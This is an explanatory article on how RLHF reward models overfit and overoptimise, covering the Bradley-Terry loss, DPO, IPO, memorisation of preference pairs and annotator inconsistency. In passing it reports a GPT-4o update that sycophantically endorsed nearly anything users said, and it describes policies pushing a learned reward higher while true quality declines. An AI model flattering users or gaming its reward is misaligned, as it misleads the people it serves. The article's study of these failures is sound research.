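# Reward models that overfit to particular feedback, and how aligned behaviour generalises to new people and contexts

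## How human comparisons become a reward and then a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model is first trained to continue text. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this initial training. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a note on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through RLHF and related training, answered in two sentences.

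Developers use human judgement here because nobody can write down a rule for much of what makes an answer good. A program can check a sum, but not whether advice is cautious enough or an explanation suits the person who wanted it. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written the better one. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models to imitate good answers and to solve problems whose results software can verify.

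### The three training steps

The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). In an invented example, a runner types, "My knee has hurt since Sunday. Can I still race this Saturday?"

**Demonstrations.** Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. For the runner's question, a contractor might write a short reply that asks about swelling. After enough examples, the model answers questions instead of continuing their text, though the quality of its answers varies a good deal.

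**The reward model.** The model now produces several responses to the same prompt, and an annotator (a person whose judgements become training data) ranks them. Suppose it gives two responses to the runner's question. Response A is: "Yes. Rest until Thursday, take ibuprofen before the start and run the first half slowly." Response B is: "It depends. If the knee is swollen or hurts when you walk, skip the race and see someone about it. If it is only stiff, try a gentle jog on Thursday and decide then." The annotator picks A because it answers the question and gives the runner a plan. The prompt, the two responses and her label make up one comparison, or preference pair. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons.

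A reward model turns these pairs into scores. It is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and a reward function $r$, the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

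If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or about 0.69. Training adjusts the model so that the choices annotators actually made become more probable. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other, it minimises the loss

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

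The runner's pair adds $-\log 0.69$, about 0.37, to the loss. If the annotator had picked B, the same scores would have added $-\log 0.31$, about 1.17, and training would have lowered A's score and raised B's until B's was higher.

Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding five to both changes nothing, and a score means little unless compared with another score for the same prompt. If ten annotators had judged the runner's pair and split seven to three, the best-fitting difference would be $\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85. With only one label, there is no best-fitting difference, because the loss on that pair keeps falling however wide the gap grows. In practice, the gap stays limited because training ends and the same parameters have to fit thousands of other pairs.

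**Policy training.** The policy is the language model that learns to produce responses the reward model scores highly. InstructGPT's policy received about 31,000 prompts from customers. It produced a response to each one, the reward model scored the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted the policy towards responses with higher scores. No annotator judges the responses during this process. If the reward model has learned from the runner's pair to give high scores to a firm "yes" and a plan, the policy will offer firm plans to people with sore ankles too.

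The usual objective includes a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model after training on the demonstrations. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to produce A and B. With $\beta = 1$, the reward difference of 0.8 makes A about 2.2 times as likely as B, which matches the 69 per cent chance that the reward model gives of the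 annotator preferring A. With $\beta = 0.1$, A becomes about 3,000 times as likely. A developer who chooses a small $\beta$ can therefore turn a mild preference in the labels into something the model nearly always does.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges this solution to write the reward as $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt by subtracting their rewards. Developers can then put the language model's probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

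### What "the intended preference" can mean

Whether the annotator labelled the runner's pair correctly depends on what the label should record.

One answer is what she herself would choose with time to think. If she has raced on sore knees for twenty years and would pick A again tomorrow, the label is right by that standard.

Another answer is the view of the people the model will serve. Many who ask this question are new to running and cannot tell stiffness from injury, and most of them might well want B if they knew the risk. On that reading, the label is wrong. "What users want" can also mean either what pleases them now or what they would endorse later. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes a case from April 2025 in which OpenAI trained an update of GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. The update scored well on offline benchmarks, and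 users preferred it in side-by-side trials. But it also endorsed nearly anything a user said, including one user's claim to be a god and a prophet, and OpenAI withdrew it after three days. The votes may still have accurately recorded what users liked at the time.

The remaining answer is a written guideline, and one project can have two, as InstructGPT did. While annotators were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it reversed the order. A much more helpful answer could still rank higher if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes domains such as medical advice. So A is a defensible choice under the training instructions, but the evaluation instructions favour B. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the reversal and said that training a model to put harmlessness first raises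 hard design questions, such as when it should refuse, which they left for later work.

Real labels mix all of this together. InstructGPT's annotators had to infer what a user wanted from the prompt alone, and researchers settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that they had aligned the model to their annotators, to themselves because they wrote the instructions, and implicitly to the customers who supplied the prompts. Lambert's *Lecture 8* still lists as an open question whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values. This ambiguity matters because what counts as an error depends on whose preferences the reward model was meant to capture. A model that exactly reproduces the runner-annotator's taste has succeeded if the target was her considered view, but failed if the target was to serve novices. Collecting more labels from her will not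 resolve which is the case.

### Three inferences

Whichever interpretation a developer adopts, getting from human comparisons to good behaviour in use requires three inferences, and each can fail even if the others hold.

The first step is to infer the annotators' preferences from a finite set of labels. Suppose an annotator chose answer A over answer B, and A is shorter, opens with "Yes" and mentions a drug. Any of these features could explain the choice. Many comparisons narrow down the possible reasons, provided the features vary independently of one another. But a large enough model can also fit some pairs by memorising them, without learning any reason for the choice.

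RLHF also assumes that rewards measured from annotators "in a controlled setting" match what later users want, according to *Over Optimization*, a later chapter of Lambert's textbook. In an early check, Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the unfamiliar group's choices 69.6 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for annotators whose labels they had trained on. That is a small loss, especially as the training annotators agreed with one another on only about 73 per cent of comparisons. But the test covered only one small team working to one set of instructions, so it gives little reason for confidence about anyone outside that team.

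The last step is from the situations in training to new ones. The runner might instead write, "I had chest pain on Sunday's run. Can I still race?" The annotator who liked a firm plan for the knee would almost certainly want a different kind of answer here, but her label doesn't record that.

Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) gave an early general statement of this last difficulty in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a survey of 95 papers. They called human feedback "inherently incomplete" because the space of possible behaviours is too large to cover and nobody knows its full extent. For example, a model trained on safe responses to prompts that deny the Holocaust may also respond safely to the same denial in other words. But it will not necessarily do so when someone denies that the earth is round or that vaccines work, let alone when someone asks how to build a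 bomb. They argue that a person's values tend to show up in similar ways across situations, and that no one can guarantee the same of a language model.

Kirk and colleagues argue that training cannot guarantee this generalisation, but they did not test how often it fails. InstructGPT offers some evidence on both sides. More than 96 per cent of its training data was in English, yet it could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, at least in examples that the researchers picked by hand. But it also accepted false premises in questions that any annotator would have known how to handle. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that too few of the training prompts contained false premises.

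### Overfitting and overoptimisation

A reward model overfits when it learns features of its training comparisons that do not hold in new ones. This can happen before any policy is trained against it. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted in one pass, because the same response could appear in as many as eight pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented this and improved accuracy on held-out comparisons.

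Overoptimisation appears only when a policy trains against the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the word for the point at which pushing a learned score higher starts to harm the true objective, and measures the effect. In the runner's case, overfitting would mean that the reward model scores A highly because it has memorised that exchange, and then misjudges a new pair about an ankle. Overoptimisation could occur even if the reward model ranked the new pair correctly. If more confident plans kept getting higher scores, training might push the policy towards advice more reckless than anything an annotator had compared.

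Lambert distinguishes overfitting, a failure to generalise, from overoptimisation, a problem of measurement. The distinction is useful but probably too sharp, because overoptimisation often involves a failure to generalise too. The new policy produces responses unlike the old policy's, and Gao and colleagues expected the reward model's failures on these unfamiliar responses to cause most of the decline in true quality. An ordinary held-out test will miss these failures because its comparisons usually contain responses from the old policy.

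Overfitting also makes overoptimisation worse. Lambert, following a 2023 talk by John Schulman, lists three sources of error: a reward model that cannot represent the preferences, one that has overfitted its training set, and a policy that trains too hard against the reward model. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates the amount of data to the amount of training it can support. In its analysis, the true improvement over the starting model grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed between the policy and the starting model. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, more optimisation brings no gain and risks a loss. Taken at face value, the rule means that doubling the useful KL divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.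 The rule closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons, though a large reward model stood in for the human annotators.

Gao and colleagues used the same kind of stand-in, a "gold" reward model that supplies the labels, so the preferred response is better by definition. They noted that this setup leaves out the difference between human labels and what people actually intend. Because of that difference, optimising against human labels can do harm even if the reward model has learned them faithfully. Such an experiment has no equivalent of the runner's comparison, where the label is correct under one guideline but not under another.

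## Memorising individual comparisons

In a language model, having to fit all the other pairs helps limit the score gap on a comparison that has only one label. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) removed this constraint by replacing the reward model with a table that holds one score for each possible answer, so that they could study the effect of the loss alone.

### How one label can outweigh a thousand

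The example has three options. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 each have a true reward of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator prefers option 1 to either of the others with probability $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons of options 1 and 2 and one comparison of options 1 and 3.

The thousand comparisons give a good estimate. Option 1 should win about 731 of them, which makes the best-fitting difference $\ln(731/269)$, almost exactly the true value of 1. Chance will seldom move the estimate by more than about 0.15.

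The single comparison gives no usable estimate of $r_1 - r_3$. If the label favours option 1, the loss approaches zero as this difference goes to plus infinity. If it favours option 3, which happens with probability 0.27, the difference goes to minus infinity, and a policy trained on those scores always picks option 3, whose true reward is 0. The other thousand labels cannot correct this, because they carry no information about option 3. The KL penalty cannot correct it either, because the exact solution multiplies each option's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and an infinite reward overwhelms any finite $\beta$.

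Even when a lucky label gets the ranking right, the fitted model gives option 3 no chance of winning, although annotators would choose it 27 times in 100. Each of those choices would add an infinite loss on new data.

Zhu and colleagues turn the example into a theorem. For any number of comparisons $n$ above 500, they construct a three-option problem in which each comparison involves option 3 with probability $1/n$. The data contain exactly one such comparison with probability at least 0.36, and it favours option 3 with probability at least 0.26. So with probability at least 0.09, the fitted scores' expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true scores by an arbitrarily large amount, and the policy picks a worthless option. The risk grows with the number of options. If ten worthless options had each been compared with option 1 once, at least one would have been preferred to it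 with probability $1 - 0.73^{10}$, about 96 per cent.

The proof shows that such problems exist, but not how common they are. It uses a rare pair that gets rarer as the dataset grows. If each pair kept a fixed share of the comparisons, the estimates would converge on the true rewards, by a standard result that Zhu and colleagues also quote. The proof also assumes that training reaches the minimum and that scores are stored in a table, where a label on one answer has no effect on the score of a similar one. A language model does share what it learns between answers, which might correct the score of a mislabelled exchange or spread the error to similar exchanges. Zhu and colleagues call unbalanced data the root cause of both overfitting and overoptimisation, but their theorem shows only that it is sufficient, and they acknowledge in their conclusion that bias in the labels may also contribute.

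### Stopping early and softening the labels

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Zhu and colleagues show that if all scores start equal, one gradient step gives each option a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. Suppose option 3 won its only comparison. Option 1 then has a net count of about 461, option 2 has −462 and option 3 has 1, so early stopping still ranks option 1 first. But the scores are far from the truth. Options 2 and 3 are equally bad, yet option 2 scores far lower because annotators saw it more often.

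Iterative data smoothing lets training continue and changes the labels as it goes:

1. Give every comparison a label $y = 1$, meaning full confidence in the response the annotator chose.
2. Train the reward model for one epoch (one pass through the data) on the loss $-\,y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice.
3. Move each label part of the way towards the model's prediction, $y \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,y + \gamma\,p$, where $\gamma$ sets the size of the move.
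4. Go back to step 2 with the new labels.

Zhu and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.7$ with language models. If the model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.6 after the first epoch, its label drops from 1 to $0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72$. The best-fitting gap between the pair's two scores is then $\ln(0.72/0.28)$, or 0.94, instead of infinite. If similar comparisons went the other way and the model gives the chosen response a probability of only 0.3, the label drops to 0.51 and training pulls the two scores towards a tie.

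In the table of scores, a frequently compared pair reaches roughly the right difference in score before its labels have changed much. For a rarely compared pair, the label drifts to one half before the scores have moved, so the two options stay about level and the algorithm in effect ignores the comparison.

However, the drift continues for as long as training does. Zhu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and training to a stationary point, every option ends up with the same score. The method therefore depends on choosing step sizes and a stopping time that fit the frequent pairs and leave the rare ones untouched. Zhu and colleagues also tried a variant in which the true rewards are a stationary point, but it did worse and overfitted in preliminary experiments.

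In the language-model experiments, a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the annotators, and labels were sampled from its Bradley-Terry probabilities. Reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two epochs of ordinary training, but with smoothing their test loss kept falling. When scored by the 6-billion-parameter model, a policy trained against an ordinary reward model got worse within a few thousand steps, while one trained against a smoothed reward model kept improving. The test suited the method because the noise was random and exactly the kind the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If annotators had tended to make the same mistake, the reward model would have learned to predict it, and smoothing would have moved the careful annotators' labels towards it.

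### Nine responses, thirty-six comparisons

A reward model can also overfit because it trains on the same judgement many times, as InstructGPT's did. Ranking $K$ responses produces $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so a ranking of nine produces 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them.

Those 36 labels are far from independent. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 ways, whereas 36 separate yes-or-no labels allow about 69 billion combinations. If an annotator misreads one mediocre response and ranks it first, it wins all eight of its comparisons. In a shuffled dataset, the reward model trains on those eight comparisons at different times, and each update can widen the scoring gap left by the last. This is how Ouyang and colleagues' reward model overfit in a single pass.

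The solution was to treat all 36 pairs as one training example. The model scores each of the nine responses once, which takes nine runs instead of 36. Training then averages the losses from the 36 score differences and makes a single update. The averaging also stops a prompt with nine ranked responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. The labels are as correlated as before, but the model now adjusts to them only once per pass through the training data.

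Ouyang and colleagues found that a second pass through the data also caused overfitting. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) likewise got their best validation results after one epoch on two newer datasets. By the third epoch, accuracy had fallen from 65 to 63 per cent on one and from 72 to 69 per cent on the other. One epoch therefore still seems a sensible default for a reward model, at least at the modest sizes these researchers used.

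The same rule would have been wrong for InstructGPT's demonstration stage. Validation loss rose after one epoch there too, but the team trained for 16 because reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving. A rising loss means that the model's probabilities have become less accurate, but this doesn't necessarily make its answers worse. In the reward models of Verhoeven and colleagues, accuracy also fell, so the models had become worse at picking the preferred response.

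### What reward models memorise in real preference data

A fall in accuracy does not identify the comparisons that a model has memorised. Verhoeven and colleagues measured this pair by pair, using counterfactual memorisation:

$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_w \succ y_l)\,\big|\,\text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_w \succ y_l)\,\big|\,\text{pair not in training}\big].$$

Suppose models trained on the runner's comparison give the annotator's choice an average probability of 0.95, and models trained without it give 0.55. The memorisation score is the difference, 0.40. A pair scores zero whether both averages are 0.95 or both are 0.2, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed the two averages separately.

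To estimate them, they trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of the data. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from five. The base model was Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, and they used adapters to train about 2 per cent of its parameters. They trained for three epochs, well past the best point, to make memorisation more visible.

Both datasets contain conversations in which the person who wrote the prompt also judged the responses. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 participants, including samples chosen to match the British and American censuses. Participants received no guidelines on what makes a good response, and some were steered towards controversial topics. Community Alignment covers 3,196 participants in five countries, and Verhoeven and colleagues kept a balanced, English-speaking subset of them.

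| | PRISM | Community Alignment (English subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,396 in 38 countries | about 770 in India and the United States |
| Conversations | about 8,000 | about 17,800 |
| Preference pairs | about 57,900 | about 137,000 |
| Source of responses | 21 models in the first turn; the winner supplies both responses in later turns | one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, sampled to vary in stance |
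| What users recorded | a score from 1 to 100 for each response | the best of four responses |

The reward models predicted most pairs correctly whether or not they had trained on them, and strongly memorised pairs were rare. To find out what set those pairs apart, Verhoeven and colleagues labelled every response for 84 properties, such as length, politeness and refusal, and added what the datasets recorded about users and models. They then trained a small network to predict the memorisation scores from these features and estimated how much each feature contributed to each prediction. The network explained only 39 per cent of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and 33 per cent on Community Alignment. The researchers found three patterns.

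The reward models memorised pairs in which the user strongly preferred one response. A strong preference was associated with much better predictions on pairs in the training data, but made little difference on other pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues think an ideal reward model would do the opposite, using general rules for obvious cases and memorising only close or controversial ones. They think the Bradley-Terry loss encourages models to memorise the obvious cases instead, because a model can safely reduce the loss by widening the gap in scores on pairs it already gets right.

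This reading is uncertain, partly because the training loss on PRISM included the user's margin, which gave the reward models direct information about which pairs the user felt strongly about. The pattern also appeared on Community Alignment, where the loss did not include margins. But users there recorded no margins, so Verhoeven and colleagues had to estimate them from cases where several people judged the same responses. "Easy" may also be the wrong word, because a user who scores one answer about abortion 100 and another 1 has a clear preference, but a stranger might have no way of guessing it.

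**Traces of how the dataset was built.** In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which of the 21 models had written each response. The reward models never saw the models' names, so they must have picked up on style. They learned to rank the models in nearly the same order as the users did. When a usually unpopular model won a comparison, a reward model that had trained on that comparison did moderately worse than usual, and one that had not did much worse. The reward models had therefore learned a general rule about which models' answers are better and memorised the exceptions. This rule helps on a test set made with the same 21 models, but it is of little use during policy training, when the reward model has to choose between two responses from a single new model.

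In Community Alignment, user characteristics were the most important factor after the margin. Most of the effect came from people who had at most finished secondary school. The reward models predicted their choices much worse when those users were missing from training. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and others in their English or their topics, but nearly all of them came from a second recruitment wave, which was about 13 per cent of the sample and was meant to bring in people with less education. They conclude that the reward models had memorised a trait specific to this wave.

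The reward model may instead have memorised the individual choices of people in the second wave because it had too few examples to learn the reasons behind them. This explanation fits the evidence at least as well. When a user from that wave was left out of training, most of the rest of the wave was usually still included. A model that had learned something common to the wave should have been able to apply it to the missing user, but this one did badly. Education and recruitment wave overlap too closely in this data to separate their effects. This matters because an artefact of recruitment should be removed, while an underrepresented group needs more data.

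The reward models applied simple rules too widely. On pairs they had not trained on, they tended to favour longer, more complex responses and ones that complied with the request. They had to memorise pairs that broke these rules. In PRISM, the most strongly memorised pairs included some where the chosen response was a single word. Refusals were also hard to predict, as were non-English responses that users preferred. When only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question, models that had not seen the pair were worse at predicting the choice, so they had not simply learned to reward agreement.

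All of these results are associations. Verhoeven and colleagues did not change the data or the models' internal workings to test whether memorisation would change too, and their estimates are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs. They repeated the PRISM analysis with a 3-billion-parameter model and fewer runs. The scores correlated strongly with those of the smaller model, and memorisation was slightly higher, but this is weak evidence about reward models with tens of billions of parameters.

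Verhoeven and colleagues also left out whole users, so that no user's taste could leak from training into the test. Leaving out one user removes an average of about 41 pairs in PRISM and 178 in Community Alignment. This makes the measure's name a little misleading, because a high score for the runner's pair could mean that the model had memorised that exchange or that it had learned her annotator's taste from the annotator's other pairs. They reply that scores vary much more within users than between them. A general difference between users is thus unlikely to explain the results, but a model that learned someone's taste would still improve more on some of their pairs than on others.

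### Rare cases that a model has to memorise

This memorisation may not be harmful. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner often cannot do well without it. Verhoeven and colleagues adapted his measure of memorisation, which is how much more likely a model is to give an example its recorded label when that example is in the training set than when it is left out.

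Most natural data has a long tail, with a few common kinds of case and many rare ones. Photographs of birds, for example, vary by species, angle and background. In a dataset of $n$ examples, some kinds will appear exactly once. If nothing else in the data reveals the right label, the learner either memorises the example or risks getting that kind wrong in future. Memorising it is useful if the kind makes up about one in $n$ future cases, and nearly useless if it is much rarer than that. The learner can't tell from a single example how common its kind is, so it has to memorise the nearly useless examples to benefit from the useful ones.

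Feldman puts a price on refusing to do so:

$$\mathrm{err}(A) \;\ge\; \mathrm{opt} + \tau_1\,\mathbb{E}[\text{number of single examples that } A \text{ gets wrong}], \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}.$$

Here $\mathrm{err}(A)$ is the expected error of the learning algorithm $A$ on new data, $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest error any algorithm could achieve, $\alpha$ is how often a kind of case occurs, and $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only ones of their kind. With ten equally common labels, the best possible error is about 15 per cent, and the error of an algorithm that does not fit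 the training data well is about 7 points higher.

Suppose the data contains only one comparison about the runner's chest pain, in which the annotator chose "Stop running and see a doctor today" over a firm training plan. In every comparison about sore knees and ankles, the firm plan won. A reward model that does not memorise the chest-pain comparison will keep favouring plans. Iterative data smoothing could make this more likely, because it moves the label towards the model's own prediction, which is wrong in this case.

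Feldman's argument also covers labels that may be wrong. Fitting the only example of its kind still helps if its recorded label is more likely to be right than any other, but the benefit shrinks as that margin narrows. In the three-option example, the single label gives the true order with probability 0.73 and the reverse with probability 0.27. The margin is 0.46, so fitting the label is worth a little under half as much as fitting one that is certain to be right. If there are many examples similar to a wrongly labelled one, they already indicate the right answer, so memorising the wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm.

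Experiments support the theory for ordinary classification. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that the results agreed with earlier ones on images, but also warns that memorisation can hurt when many labels are wrong. This is a bigger concern for preference data than for photographs of birds, because InstructGPT's annotators often disagreed with one another.

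A high memorisation score also doesn't show whether a pair was worth memorising. *SoK* (2023), a review of the field, points out that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones are statistically indistinguishable during training, and that some memorised examples have no significant effect on any test case. Verhoeven and colleagues did not test whether memorising high-margin pairs is wasteful, which would require removing some of them and checking whether predictions on other people's comparisons got worse. The direct evidence of harm in their experiments is that accuracy fell by two or three points between the first epoch and the third, and that drop reflects everything the models learned in that time.

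The arguments of Feldman and of Zhu and colleagues conflict less than they first appear to. Feldman counts errors, so a score gap of 0.1 in the right direction is as good as a gap of 50. In the three-option example, the problem is the size of the gap, because policy training turns a large gap into a near-certain choice. A reward model can memorise which response won its only comparison and still keep the two scores fairly close together.

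### The same fault without a reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, and it has the same weakness. Write $h$ for how far training has shifted the log odds between the chosen and the rejected response:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The DPO loss on a pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider a pair on which 80 per cent of people would choose the same response. With one label, the observed share can only be 0 or 100 per cent. Even three labels will all favour the popular response about half the time. Whenever the labels are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, and at its minimum the policy never produces the rejected response. This happens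 at any value of $\beta$, so the penalty no longer keeps the policy near its starting point.

Azar and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model gives some accidental protection against overfitting. Regularisation keeps its scores finite even where fitting the data exactly would require infinite ones, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection, although developers can still stop training early.

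Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log odds of being preferred, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which has no upper limit. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 counts for as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. IPO maximises $p$ itself, which cannot exceed 1, minus the usual KL penalty. For a labelled pair, this leads to a squared loss with a fixed target:

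$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is $h = 5$, which multiplies the odds of the chosen response by about 148. If training raises $h$ above 5, the loss increases again.

DPO and IPO differ most clearly when a single label replaces ten labels split eight to two. At $\beta = 0.1$, with the ten labels, DPO multiplies the odds by about a million and IPO multiplies them by about 20. With the single label, IPO's factor rises to about 148, while DPO's has no limit. The two methods use $\beta$ differently, so a developer would not choose the same value for both, but no choice of $\beta$ makes DPO's factor finite for the single label.

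IPO limits the damage from a bad label but does not detect it. If the annotator chose the worse response, the odds still shift 148-fold in the wrong direction. IPO also uses the same target for a pair with one label as for a pair on which a thousand people agreed, so it cannot account for the amount of evidence.

IPO's result also depends on the starting model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can reach zero loss on a pair and still leave the rejected response more likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, this happens if the starting model favoured the rejected response by more than 148 to 1. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that both responses can also become much less likely than they were at the start, because the loss depends only on the ratio between them. Azar and colleagues tested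 IPO against DPO only on small bandit problems, where IPO avoided the overfitting their theory predicted for DPO. Those problems have a handful of possible answers and no prompts to generalise across, so the results do not show how much IPO helps a language model with comparisons it has not seen.

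## Annotator error, unstable judgement and real disagreement

Early stopping, smoothed labels and IPO can all limit the influence of a single label, but none can show whether the label is wrong. Suppose most annotators would have picked B, the cautious answer to the runner, but one picked A. She may have misread an answer, or she may disagree with the others. The dataset contains the same label either way, but a developer should discard it if she misread and probably keep it if she disagrees.

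### Four explanations for one label

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use research on surveys and decision-making to sort annotators' responses into four kinds. Any of the four could explain the choice of A.

The annotator may have made a slip, such as skipping the end of response B or clicking the wrong button. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a measurement artefact. The remedy is a better interface or more careful annotators.

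The annotator may also have no opinion. If she has never run and doesn't care which answer is better, she still has to choose one. Survey researchers call such a response a non-attitude, and a label based on one contains no information about anyone's values. Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave essentially random answers.

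She may also have formed her view only when asked to choose, which psychologists call a constructed preference. Both answers have merits, and she might pick A if she notices its clear plan, or B if she has just read a prompt about an injury. Her choice reflects something she cares about, but a small change in wording could reverse it.

Finally, she may pick A every time because she has raced on sore knees for twenty years. That is a genuine preference, even if few people share it.

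The main way to tell these apart is to ask again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating an item later, rewording it, swapping the order of the two responses, and checking whether the annotator takes a similar position on related items. Someone with no opinion should answer inconsistently when the item is repeated, and someone who decides on the spot should often change her answer when it is reworded. But an annotator can pass every test and still be answering a different question from her colleagues. She may take "helpful" to mean "answers the question", while they take it to mean "keeps the user safe".

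One example from Ghafouri and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell these kinds of response apart. A PRISM user asked whether Kanye is a good role model, and the AI declined to take a position. The user scored this response 87 out of 100 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues classify this as a constructed preference, because the response could seem either balanced or evasive. That is plausible, but a user who skimmed the response or had no interest in Kanye could have produced the same two scores. A user who consistently dislikes evasive answers might also have given the 87 because the other responses on the screen were worse. The scores fit all of these explanations, so the classification rests on a researcher's reading of the content. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of response can produce identical patterns.

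### How often people contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in PRISM by using a text-similarity model to find near-identical prompts scored by the same user. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of the 683 pairs (19.9 per cent).

That rate is doubtful. In 70 of the 136 pairs, the prompts were identical but the responses were not, and a user may have had good reason to score different responses differently. The same paper finds a rate of 54.9 per cent in a robustness check that uses the same similarity threshold but covers 43,933 pairs. It does not explain the difference. PRISM users scored several responses to the same prompt, so the larger pool may consist mostly of pairs of those responses.

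The strictest test left 44 inconsistent cases with the same user, prompt, response and model. The two scores differed by 35 points on average.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | The neutral answer about Kanye, scored 87 and 54 |
| Slip | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
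| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a remark about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

These counts do not show how common each kind is in PRISM, because Ghafouri and colleagues classified only inconsistent scores. They also attributed every inconsistency on generic exchanges, such as greetings, to having no opinion, but this only weakly supports their classification because the type of content was one of its criteria.

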